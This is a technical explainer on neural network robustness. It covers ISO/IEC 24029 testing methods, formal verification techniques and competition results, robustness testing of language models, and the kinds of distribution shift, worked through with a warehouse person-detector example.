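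Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that leaving out unrealistic images does not solve the problem if a chain of small steps connects all the realistic inputs. In the warehouse, for example, a video can start with an empty aisle and show a man stepping into view a millimetre at a time. If each image differs from the next by less than ε, a globally robust detector has to give all of them the same answer. It must either report a person in the empty aisle or miss the man when he is standing in full view. The result does not apply if a wide gap separates the classes, as it might for a sorter that receives only red or blue balls.

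Researchers have weakened the requirement in several ways. *Differential Zonotopes* describes a version that covers only inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. If high confidence means a score of at least 1, changes below 1/3 per coordinate cannot alter any of the small classifier's high-confidence "person" decisions. The guarantee excludes inputs near the boundary, so a warehouse vehicle might have to slow down whenever the detector's confidence is low. Confident answers can also be wrong. If the network confidently misses a man in a dark coat, the guarantee only ensures that it will also miss him in slightly different images.

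Another option is to let the safe distance depend on the input and shrink towards the boundary. Hornischer considers this too weak because the distance could be smaller than the computer's precision, and because a typical network that reports a stop sign when its score exceeds 0.9 would count as robust in reporting stop signs no matter how badly it was trained. Hornischer finds a probabilistic version more promising, which requires the behaviour to occur with high probability among similar inputs.

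### When the output should change

The example of the man in the video also shows that the output should sometimes change. The right answer is "nobody" at the start of the video and "person" at the end. Requiring the output to stay the same makes sense only for changes that don't affect the right answer.

Limiting the size of a change does not always ensure this. Suppose a man 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands 12 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. He fills at most 142 by 42 pixels, or 1.9% of a 640 by 480 image. A limit that allows any alteration of up to 2% of the pixels therefore allows replacing him with a picture of the empty floor behind him. A detector that passes the worst-case form would have to keep reporting a person in an image that no longer shows one.

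The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 suggests testing stability by randomly swapping neighbouring letters in a text and checking whether the output stays the same. This works for most typing errors, but a swap can also change the meaning, as when "united" becomes "untied". The draft has a better criterion for software that classifies text as positive or negative. After someone adds a positive phrase, the software's confidence that the text is positive should rise, or at least not fall by more than a certain threshold.

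If *y*(*x*) is the right answer for *x*, the worst-case form can require *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*(*c*(*x*)) instead of *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). This is better for safety because it excludes answers that are stable but wrong. But it requires knowing the right answer after every change, which for millions of altered images is practical only if a rule supplies the answers. Even a rule such as "darkening the image does not remove the person" fails once the image is completely black.

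### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

The ISO/IEC 24029 series divides robustness into four properties. The warehouse examples below are hypothetical, and the second assumes a network that estimates distances, like the one in the annex to TR 5469.

| Property | What engineers check | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when inputs change | "Person" remains "person" when the image gets up to 10% darker |
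| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when inputs change | The estimated distance moves by at most 0.2 metres under the same darkening |
| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most, in order | The most influential pixels are on the person, not on the shelf behind |
| Reachability | Whether the system can get into certain states over many steps | The vehicle can never touch a person who is standing still |

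Stability is closest to the worst-case form. ISO/IEC lets engineers either check whether the variation stays under a threshold or measure the size of the stable region, which is 1/3 per coordinate for the small classifier at (1, 1). ISO/IEC advises against using stability for chaotic systems, in which a tiny change in the input should sometimes lead to a very different output.

Sensitivity suits networks that output numbers. A distance estimate must change with its input to be useful, so engineers limit how far it may change. The standard's note on sensitivity contradicts the definition above it. Under the definition, a more sensitive network's output varies more, but the note describes such a network as less likely to change its output when input changes are informative. The 2022 ISO/IEC draft described sensitivity as responding to informative changes, so the mistake probably arose in editing.

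The draft of 24029-3 adds to the confusion by defining sensitivity partly as the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood. Under that definition, the outputs of a more sensitive network would vary less. A test report that gives the figure of 0.2 metres avoids the problem.

Relevance concerns the reasons for an output. A network might recognize vehicles by their wheels, which seems sensible, or by the road beneath them, which would fail in a car park. ISO/IEC accepts that experts may disagree about how to rank these features by importance, and suggests a vote as one way to settle it. A vote does not show that the majority is correct, so relevance is weaker evidence than a measured miss rate.

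Reachability differs most from the other properties because it concerns a sequence of actions and their effects. It requires a model of the surroundings. Suppose a vehicle travels at 1.5 metres per second, needs 1.125 metres to brake, and receives its first image of a person standing still when it is 3 metres away. At ten images a second, it travels 0.15 metres for each image in which the detector misses the person. After 12 misses in a row the vehicle still stops 7.5 centimetres short, but after 13 it hits the person. Avoiding a collision therefore depends on whether the detector can miss the same person 13 times in a row, and an average miss rate of 4% is not enough to determine that. The limit would be lower for a faster vehicle. Reachability is defined generally, but checking it requires a description of a particular machine and place.

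### In-domain and out-of-distribution robustness

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 also distinguishes in-domain robustness, which concerns special conditions within the intended domain, from out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns conditions that typically occur outside it. For the German speech recognition system, background voices and a cheap microphone are in-domain conditions, while Austrian German is out of distribution.

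Suppose the system gets 8% of words wrong in clear German, 11% with a cheap microphone and 14% in Austrian German. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, it is robust to the microphone but not to Austrian German, so a company in Vienna can't rely on the 8% figure.

The classification becomes unclear when the inputs are familiar but their proportions change. The draft's general clause counts such cases as out of distribution, including the speech system whose users are 80% men instead of equal numbers of men and women. But the draft also describes "distribution-shift robustness", which concerns data distributed differently from the training data, under the heading "In-domain robustness assessment", so the same case could belong to either category.

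One possible explanation is that the two passages use different baselines. The general clause compares the data with the intended domain, and the later passage compares them with the training data. These can give different results, as they did for the image taken at 25 lux. But the later passage also includes "other real-world changes in the deployment environment", and some of these, such as a move to Austria, would take a system out of its domain.

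The draft's method based on performance drops has a similar problem. It compares performance on in-domain and out-of-domain data, but its examples include random noise and adversarial inputs, which the draft elsewhere treats as in-domain. ISO/IEC closed voting on the draft on 28 April 2026, and the final text may resolve these points.

The category matters because the draft requires organizations to document which kind of robustness they assess. Two companies could run the same test with 80% men and classify it as different kinds of robustness. Reporting whether each input is inside the stated domain and, separately, whether the proportions have changed would be more informative. If the system gets 6% of words wrong for men and 10% for women, its overall error rate is 8% with equal numbers and 6.8% with 80% men. With 80% women it would be 9.2%, although the system would process each person's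 speech the same way.

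## How robustness is tested and proved

Engineers can test a robustness claim by running the system on some of the inputs that the claim covers, or prove it with a calculation that covers all of them. In the ISO/IEC 24029 series, Part 3 (still a draft) deals with statistical tests, and Part 2 deals with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a precisely stated requirement.

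### Statistical tests

The simplest method in ISO/IEC's draft of part 3 is to measure performance in normal and abnormal conditions with the same metric and report the drop. In the staged test, the person detector has 10 misses per 1,000 encounters in good light and 40 in dim light, so the drop is 3 percentage points. The method requires labelled data for both conditions, and the two data sets should differ mainly in the light. Photographing each scene twice, once with the lamps turned down, achieves this better than collecting separate images by day and by night.

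The draft's pass rule compares the measured drop with a threshold and does not mention sampling error. Suppose the threshold is 2 percentage points and the engineers stage 100 encounters in each condition. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% in one condition and 4% in the other would then pass about one time in four by luck.

A second method applies one programmed change to many inputs and counts how often the system fails. The draft's example is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020 for testing language software. One test adds a random web address to the end of a social media post and checks that the output stays the same. The method needs no labels because it compares the outputs before and after the change. For the same reason, it can't catch a detector that misses a man in both an image and its darkened copy. It also covers only changes that somebody has thought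 of and can program.

The third method estimates the smallest change that could alter a decision. It measures how steeply the score changes at sampled points near an input, then uses the steepest slope it estimates from them to calculate a safe distance. For the classifier with the score 2*a* − *b*, the slope is √5 everywhere, so the estimate at (1, 1) is exactly 1/√5, or about 0.447. In a real network the slope varies, and the estimated distance could be too large if the samples miss a steeper point.

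The fourth method, borrowed from reliability engineering, estimates the probability that a random change breaks the requirement. If *a* and *b* each vary by up to 0.34 around (1, 1), the small classifier changes its answer in 1 case out of 4,624. With 3,000 random draws, engineers would have a 52% chance of seeing no failure. Multi-level splitting finds such rare cases more efficiently. It estimates the fraction of cases where the score falls below 0.5, then the fraction of those where it falls below 0.2, and so on, and multiplies the results. Four stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a few hundred samples per stage may be enough.

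With the same limit of 0.34, an attacker who chooses the change could fool the small classifier every time. The draft therefore measures robustness to deliberate attacks as the error rate when an attack program may change each input up to a fixed limit. One such program, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step that makes the answer worse, and returns to the allowed range whenever a step goes outside it. Even if this program finds no harmful change, a better program might find one.

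### Setting the threshold

| Method | What it takes in | What it yields | Pass mark in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Two labelled data sets | Difference in performance | Depends on task and use |
| Targeted perturbation | Inputs and a programmed change | Share of inputs that fail | Depends on task and use |
| Minimum perturbation | An input and the slopes around it | Estimated safe distance | None |
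| Violation probability | An input and a distribution of changes | Estimated chance of failure | Depends on task and use |

For the three methods with a pass mark, ISO/IEC requires organizations to set the mark before the assessment, based on the "task, domain, specific use case and context" and on existing knowledge and good practice. The methods are general, but the same test report can therefore lead to a pass in one application and a fail in another. If the detector drops by 3 points, it passes in the shop if the manager tolerates a drop of 5, and fails in the warehouse if the limit is 2.

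The draft recommends using the minimum perturbation and a further method, based on the curvature of a network's outputs, only to compare models. Models can be compared without knowing how they will be used, but the comparison can't show whether the better model is good enough for a particular use.

A company could try to set the threshold from its own measurements, without considering how the system will be used. Under the draft, developers who set no threshold at the start of a project are to define one later, taking a baseline measurement of performance into account. A company that measures a drop of 3 points might then choose a limit of 3.5. The detector would pass, but the limit would be based on what the detector can do rather than what a warehouse needs.

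### What 3,000 tests without a failure establish

A system with a failure rate of 0.1% has a probability of 0.999^3000, or just under 5%, of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure. By the same reasoning as for the 149 encounters without a miss, engineers who see no failures in 3,000 tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure is 3/*n* at this confidence level, so a limit of one in a million requires three million such tests.

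The limit applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. If 300 of the 3,000 encounters were in dim light, the limit for dim light alone is about 1%. The 0.1% limit would therefore not apply to the warehouse, where half of the encounters are in dim light.

The tests also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten images a second records 3,000 in five minutes, but they may all show the same worker in the same jacket. Such a recording is closer to one test than to 3,000. If the company retrains the network, it has to start counting tests from zero again.

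### Proof, counterexample or no answer

Formal methods don't depend on how often each input occurs. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes three steps: define the system as a mathematical model, define the requirement mathematically, and check whether the model meets the requirement. The result is a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement) or no conclusion. A draft of the same standard (ISO, 2022) specified that a stability criterion has to hold throughout a stated domain, not only on a set of examples such as the validation data.

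A method is sound if it never reports a proof of something false, and complete if it always settles the question. A tiny network with two inputs illustrates the difference. Its output is

ReLU(*a* + *b*) − ReLU(*a* − *b*)

where ReLU, a very common operation in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose *a* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* between 0.4 and 0.6, and the requirement is that the output stays above 0.7.

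Abstract interpretation replaces the individual inputs with a simple shape that contains all of them, and calculates a shape that is certain to contain every output. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, if this larger shape satisfies a property, the network must satisfy it too. The simplest shape is an interval:

1. *a* + *b* lies between 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7.
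2. *a* − *b* lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. The output lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

The interval from 0.6 to 1.4 includes values below 0.7, so the calculation does not prove the requirement. The requirement does hold, though, because both ReLU inputs are positive and the output is therefore (*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = 2*b*, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval calculation is sound but incomplete. In step 4 it combines an *a* of 0.9 in the first term with an *a* of 1.1 in the second, although *a* can have only one value at a time.

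This error can grow quickly with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split a tighter calculation across two processors and used intervals for some intermediate steps. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, this moved the bounds on the output by about 2.5 to 5.6 with four layers, and by 750 to 792 with six. The bounds were still sound, but ones as wide as those for six layers would rarely prove anything.

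### Keeping track of shared inputs

A zonotope is a shape that records which quantities depend on the same input. In the example, *a* = 1 + 0.1*s* and *b* = 0.5 + 0.1*t*, where *s* and *t* lie between −1 and 1. Then *a* + *b* = 1.5 + 0.1*s* + 0.1*t* and *a* − *b* = 0.5 + 0.1*s* − 0.1*t*. Subtracting the second from the first cancels *s* and leaves 1 + 0.2*t*, so the exact range is 0.8 to 1.2, which proves the requirement. The result is exact only because ReLU changes nothing here. If the input to a ReLU can be positive or negative, the method has to enclose the ReLU's bent graph in a larger shape, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* illustrates.

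A solver instead searches for an input that breaks the requirement. In the example, it would need a *b* with 2*b* ≤ 0.7 and *b* ≥ 0.4. No *b* satisfies both conditions, which proves the requirement. If the requirement were an output above 0.9, the solver could return the counterexample *a* = 1, *b* = 0.4, where the output is 0.8.

Complete verification of ReLU networks is difficult because every ReLU whose input can have either sign doubles the number of cases, so 50 of them can create about 10^15 cases. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all ReLU networks.

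The strongest tools combine both ideas. They calculate bounds and, where these are inconclusive, split the problem into smaller parts and try again. In the example, the lower bound from intervals is 0.8 minus the width of the range of *a*. Over the full width of 0.2, the bound is 0.6. If the tool divides the range into four parts of width 0.05, the bound rises to 0.75 in each part, which is enough to prove the property that the single calculation could not.

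Reachability analysis extends such calculations to systems that act over time. For the warehouse vehicle, engineers would start with all its possible positions and speeds, compute every output the network could give, work out where the vehicle could be a tenth of a second later, and repeat. If none of these sets includes contact with a person, a collision is impossible in the model. ISO/IEC treats deterministic and non-deterministic environments separately. A person who may walk in any direction makes the environment non-deterministic, so the sets have to allow for every movement the person could make. Overestimates also accumulate. If each time step makes the set 5% too wide, it is more than four times too wide after three seconds.

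*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the term more broadly, to a single pass through a network, where a tool called CORA calculates the set of possible outputs and checks it against the specification.

### Certificates from slopes and from noise

For some networks, calculating a guarantee takes little computation. A Lipschitz constant limits how far the output can move per unit of change in the input. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a limit for the whole network. In the tiny network, the two linear layers each have a constant of √2 and ReLU has a constant of 1, so the limit is 2. At the centre of the region, (1, 0.5), the output is 1. The corners are 0.141 away, so the output can fall by at most 0.283, to 0.717. This also proves the requirement, with a single run of the network.

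For an ordinary deep network, the product of the layers' constants is usually so large that the guaranteed distance is close to zero. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers instead build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1, and train them to score the right answer well above the alternatives.

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes the majority answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the usual formula in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the majority answer has a probability of at least *p*, no change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter that answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

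For the small classifier at (1, 1) with σ = 0.5, the answer "person" has a probability *p* of 81.4%. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.894 = 0.447, which is the exact distance to the boundary. In practice, engineers must estimate *p* from a sample. If 814 of 1,000 noisy copies give "person", they can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least about 77%, which reduces the guaranteed distance to about 0.37. The certificate is probabilistic because there is a 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading.

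The guarantee covers the majority vote, not the original classifier, so the vehicle would have to use the vote in operation. With 1,000 copies of each image and ten images a second, the network would have to run 10,000 times a second.

### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Researchers compare formal verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reported eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reported eleven. The organizers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

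The networks range in size from a few hundred neurons or fewer to 138 million parameters. One set of small networks, with 300 neurons each, advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. They have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so engineers can prove properties over large parts of the input domain. The largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier, but some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to change. Parameter counts are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the allowed change.

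Two other benchmarks are closer to the person detector. One uses a simplified object detector with images of 52 by 52 pixels, less than a hundredth as many pixels as a 640 by 480 image. The other concerns a camera that moves by as little as 0.01 millimetres in a room, whereas the warehouse vehicle moves 15 centimetres between images.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner had one such failure, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Some disputes arise because a proof about exact numbers may not hold for a computer that rounds them. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to produce proofs that other software can check. Such proofs would also help safety engineers, because an assurance argument that cites a proof relies on the program that produced it.

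### Results on standard image benchmarks

Most published results use CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. When researchers test a model with attacks, they report the share of test images it still classifies correctly after an attack program has tried to change its answer. When they use proofs, they report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose classification has been proved to stay the same under every allowed change.

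*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses a standard combination of four attacks. The newest model in the ranking dated from 2024, two years before this July 2026 comparison. The certified results are newer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and up to 2 billion parameters. Ladner and colleagues' certified results come from much smaller networks, which the α,β-CROWN verifier checked on 10,000 test images each.

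| Images | Allowed change | Correct when unchanged | Correct under change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 93.6% | 75.3%, attacked | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 57.2% | 35.5%, proved | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per number | 83.5% | 66.0%, proved | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance of 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7%, proved | Hu and colleagues |
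| ImageNet | 4/255 per number | 78.8% | 62.1%, attacked | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | Distance of 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2%, proved | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Distance of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4%, proved | Hu and colleagues |

The first two rows allow the same changes, but their figures differ by about 40 points. The first figure is an upper limit, because a stronger attack could only lower it. The second is a lower limit, because some images without a proof may still be safe. The networks also differ, since training a network so that proofs succeed greatly lowers its ordinary accuracy.

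Attack-resistant models are also less accurate on unchanged images. Bunzel found that the most robust CIFAR-10 model was 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, and that the gap for ImageNet was 12.2 points. A warehouse that rarely faces attackers might lose more from the extra errors in normal operation than it gains from resisting attacks.

A low certified accuracy can be due to the verifier as much as the network. In Ladner and colleagues' report, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255, and a wider version had 60.3%. But even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images for the standard network and 14.3% for the wider one. If all of these images were safe, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, making the wider network the more robust of the two.

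The distances in Hu and colleagues' results are straight-line distances over the whole image, so they allow much less change than they seem to. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. A distance of 36/255 allows one of them to change by 36 steps on a scale of 256, or all of them by about 0.65 of a step each. The certified 81.7% is impressive as mathematics, but it doesn't cover natural changes such as fog or the dim light after a lamp goes out, which researchers test with separate benchmarks.

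### Language models

Proving a property of a language model for every possible text is infeasible because there are too many texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. Lipschitz certificates are also hard to apply to language models. Brau and colleagues explain that the standard form of attention, the operation these models use to relate words to each other, has no Lipschitz constant.

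Researchers have proved narrower properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies the next token that GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, predicts when the numbers representing its input change slightly. The method relies on a safety factor. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the unsound results in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but lowered the headline success rate for changes of 0.002 from 54% to 40%. Because the safety factor is chosen in this way, the result is weaker than a strict proof.

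Another approach is to verify a small filter in front of a chatbot. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses classifiers that recognize, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier has 128 neurons in its hidden layer. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers untried rewordings that fall inside the box, but a user's phrasing may fall outside it.

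For large language models, developers therefore rely on statistical tests. They can compare scores on original and reworded questions, or count how often typing errors, irrelevant sentences or a different order of options change an answer. Many models choose their words partly at random, so testers first need to measure how often answers change when the same question is repeated. If that happens 3% of the time, and answers change 5% of the time after typing errors are added, the errors may account for only 2 percentage points. When answers are free text, testers also need a way to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. If they use another model for this, its mistakes affect the result.

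The usual measure of robustness to deliberate attacks is the share of attacks that get the model to break its rules. This share depends heavily on how many attempts count as one attack. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

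## What distribution shift is and the forms it takes

The result of a statistical test holds for the distribution that supplied the test inputs, and a system in use often faces a different one. A distribution shift is a difference between the joint distributions of inputs and right answers in training and in use. For the person detector, the input *X* is an image and the right answer *Y* is "person" or "nobody", so the joint distribution describes how often each image occurs together with each answer. If *P* is the distribution in training and *Q* the one in use, a shift exists whenever

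*P*(*X*, *Y*) ≠ *Q*(*X*, *Y*)

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) recommends the name "dataset shift" for any such difference, taking the term from Quiñonero-Candela's *Dataset shift in machine learning* (2009), the first book on the subject. The definition sets no minimum size, so practically every system in use faces some shift. For example, the distribution has shifted if people appear in 10% of the training images and 10.1% of the images in use.

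### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution can be split in two ways:

*P*(*X*, *Y*) = *P*(*Y* ∣ *X*) *P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* ∣ *Y*) *P*(*Y*)

The first version starts with how often each input occurs, *P*(*X*), and multiplies it by the probability of each answer for that input, *P*(*Y* ∣ *X*). The second starts with how often each answer is right, and then describes the inputs that go with that answer. When the joint distribution changes, at least one factor in each version changes too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues name the cases in which one factor changes and its partner stays the same:

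| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *P*(*X*) | *P*(*Y* ∣ *X*) | More of the images are dim |
| Label shift | *P*(*Y*) | *P*(*X* ∣ *Y*) | Fewer of the images contain people |
| Concept shift | *P*(*Y* ∣ *X*) | *P*(*X*) | A new rule changes the right answer for some images |
| Concept shift | *P*(*X* ∣ *Y*) | *P*(*Y*) | People appear as often as before, but in darker coats |

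The 2012 paper calls label shift "prior probability shift", and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) also lists the names "target shift" and "global drift". The closing list in the 2012 paper misprints the condition for label shift as an unchanged *P*(*Y* ∣ *X*). The definition in the body of that paper is correct.

The darker coats fit two rows of the table. An image of a man in a dark coat still shows a person, so *P*(*Y* ∣ *X*) is unchanged and the coats also cause covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid this overlap by tying each term to a causal direction. They use "covariate shift" only where the inputs determine the answer, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and "label shift" only where the answer determines the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) is less strict and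 treats each split as convenient for one causal direction. The direction is debatable for the detector. A person in the aisle causes the image, but if *Y* is a label that somebody chose by looking at the image, the image causes the label.

### A change in the light

Suppose 90% of the people in the test images were in good light, but only 50% of those in the warehouse are. The detector misses 1% of people in good light and 4% in dim light, so its overall miss rate rises from 1.3% to 2.5%, even though the network and those two rates haven't changed. This is covariate shift, because the mix of images changes but the right answer for any given image doesn't.

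The company can predict the new rate without labelling any warehouse images. One correction for covariate shift multiplies each test error by *Q*(*X*)/*P*(*X*), which is how much more common that kind of input is in use than in the test. If the test included 900 people in good light, with 9 misses, and 100 in dim light, with 4 misses, the weights are 0.5/0.9 and 0.5/0.1. The weighted total is 5 + 20 = 25 misses per 1,000 people, or 2.5%. But one more miss in dim light would have raised the estimate to 3%. If the test had included nobody in dim light, calculating the weight for dim light would have required dividing by zero.

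It is less clear whether the rise from 1.3% to 2.5% shows a lack of robustness. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 treats a changed mix of male and female speakers as a robustness concern, and the same reasoning applies to a changed mix of lighting. But the draft also distinguishes robustness from performance analysis, which includes comparing inputs with and without some feature. If dim light is an ordinary part of the domain, comparing 1% with 4% could therefore count as performance analysis, even though the difference between them explains the whole rise.

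Whether the detector passes depends on what it is supposed to maintain. It fails if its overall miss rate must stay within 1 percentage point, but passes if its miss rate in each light must stay the same, since neither rate has changed. The overall rate rose by 1.2 points because the share of dim light grew by 0.4 and the miss rate is 3 points higher in dim light (0.4 × 3 = 1.2). The underlying weakness is therefore the detector's poor performance in dim light, which the shift makes more common. A company that promised a miss rate of "at most 4% in either light" could keep its promise under any mix of the two.

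### Fewer people in view

Suppose another detector reports 99% of people and raises a false alarm in 5% of images without anyone in them. In the test, 10% of the images contained people, but in a quiet warehouse only 1% do. For 10,000 images, the expected results are:

| | 10% with people | 1% with people |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a person | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 990 | 99 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
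| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 95.4% | 95.0% |

This is label shift. People and empty aisles look the same as before, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate don't change. Anyone who steps into the aisle still has a 1% chance of being missed, and accuracy hardly changes. But five in six stops are now false alarms, and the staff may be tempted to switch the detector off.

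Label shift can also change which decision rule is best. *A unified view of label shift estimation* gives the example of a pandemic, in which the same symptoms become more likely to mean the disease. In the quiet warehouse, an alarm has become less likely to mean a person. If misses and false alarms mattered equally, the best rule would now be to ignore every alarm, with an accuracy of 99%. Stopping for alarms is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 495/99 = 5 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. That is surely true in a warehouse, but judging so requires knowledge of the application.

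The way developers collect data can cause such a shift. For example, they often include extra images of people because people rarely appear. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this sample selection bias and treat it as a cause of shift, not a type. Discarding images at random causes no shift. Discarding dark images can produce covariate shift, and discarding nine in ten images of empty aisles produces label shift. If the choice of which images to keep depends on both the image and the answer, any of the types can result.

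### A change in the right answer

TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) gives an example of concept shift, which it calls concept drift. A sensor measures how far an operator is from a machine, and a model uses the measurements to judge how close the operator may safely come. When the machine speeds up, some distances that used to be safe no longer are. For instance, a vehicle that needs 1.125 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second with the same brakes, so an operator 1.5 metres away is far enough at the lower speed but too close at the higher one.

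The example contradicts the definition just before it. ISO/IEC defines concept drift as a change in the relationship between inputs and output that is "accompanied by a change in the distribution of the input data", but in the example the inputs stay the same. The report is similarly inconsistent about data drift, which it defines as inputs differing from those in training in a way that degrades performance. It later mentions data drift that has no apparent effect on the output. A developer who monitors only the inputs, as the definition of concept drift might suggest, would not notice that the machine had sped up.

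### Groups and new classes

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of different groups. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) expresses it as a change from Σ *α*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) to Σ *β*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*, *y*), where *p*ᵢ is the distribution within group *i*, *α*ᵢ is the group's share in training and *β*ᵢ is its share in use. Both worked examples fit this formula, with groups defined by lighting in the first and by the correct answer in the second. Subpopulation shift therefore overlaps with the types in the table.

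*Change is Hard* (2023) describes four basic kinds, each of which could affect the detector:

- In a spurious correlation, an attribute goes with the answer in training but not in use, as when everyone in the training images wears a yellow vest.
- In attribute imbalance, some attribute is rare in training, such as dim light.
- In class imbalance, one of the answers is rare.
- In attribute generalization, an attribute that occurs in use is missing from training altogether, for example if no training image shows a wheelchair.

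The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with two values each define 1,024 groups, and describing their shares of the data takes 1,023 numbers. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reduces this to 2*N* − 1 numbers for *N* attributes when one attribute always matches the label. Ten attributes then need 19 numbers. This amounts to assuming that the attributes are independent once the label is known. In a warehouse where people often crouch beside shelves that hide them, the assumption would make the most difficult group, people who are both crouching and hidden, look rarer than it is.

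A new class is an answer that never occurred in training. Suppose a network sorts images into "person", "pallet" and "empty aisle", and the warehouse buys a robot dog. None of the network's outputs is right for an image of the robot. Formally, *P*(*Y*) has changed, as in label shift, but the training data contain no images of the robot from which to learn *P*(*X* ∣ *Y*). For the two-answer detector, the robot is an unfamiliar kind of "nobody", so whether it counts as a new class depends on how the developers defined the answers.

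### Inconsistent names

The 2012 paper was written to settle the terminology, because researchers were using different names for the same shift and the same name for different shifts. One definition of covariate shift that it quotes requires *P*(*Y* ∣ *X*) to change, whereas the usual definition requires it to stay the same. Chawla co-wrote both the 2012 paper and the earlier paper that this definition comes from.

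The terminology is still confused. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses "distributional shift" only for a change in *P*(*Y* ∣ *X*), so the detector's new lighting would not qualify, and "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution over time. "Drift" usually implies change over time, whereas a shift can also be a difference between two buildings on the same day.

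"Out-of-distribution" has more than one meaning. In *Explanation Shift* (2023), it describes a whole data set whose *P*(*X*) differs from that of the training data, even if every input is familiar. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) reports that research on detecting out-of-distribution inputs deals with changes in the labels, such as new classes. A data set with the same classes but more dimly lit images than the training data is out of distribution in the first sense but not the second.

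The meaning of "domain shift", the term TR 5469 uses, depends on how "domain" is defined. In the ISO/IEC 24029 series, a domain doesn't include how often inputs occur, so going from 90% to 50% good light doesn't change it. In learning theory, a domain often means a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives their right answers. Under that definition, both the change of light and the faster machine change the domain.

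### Three explanations for the same alarms

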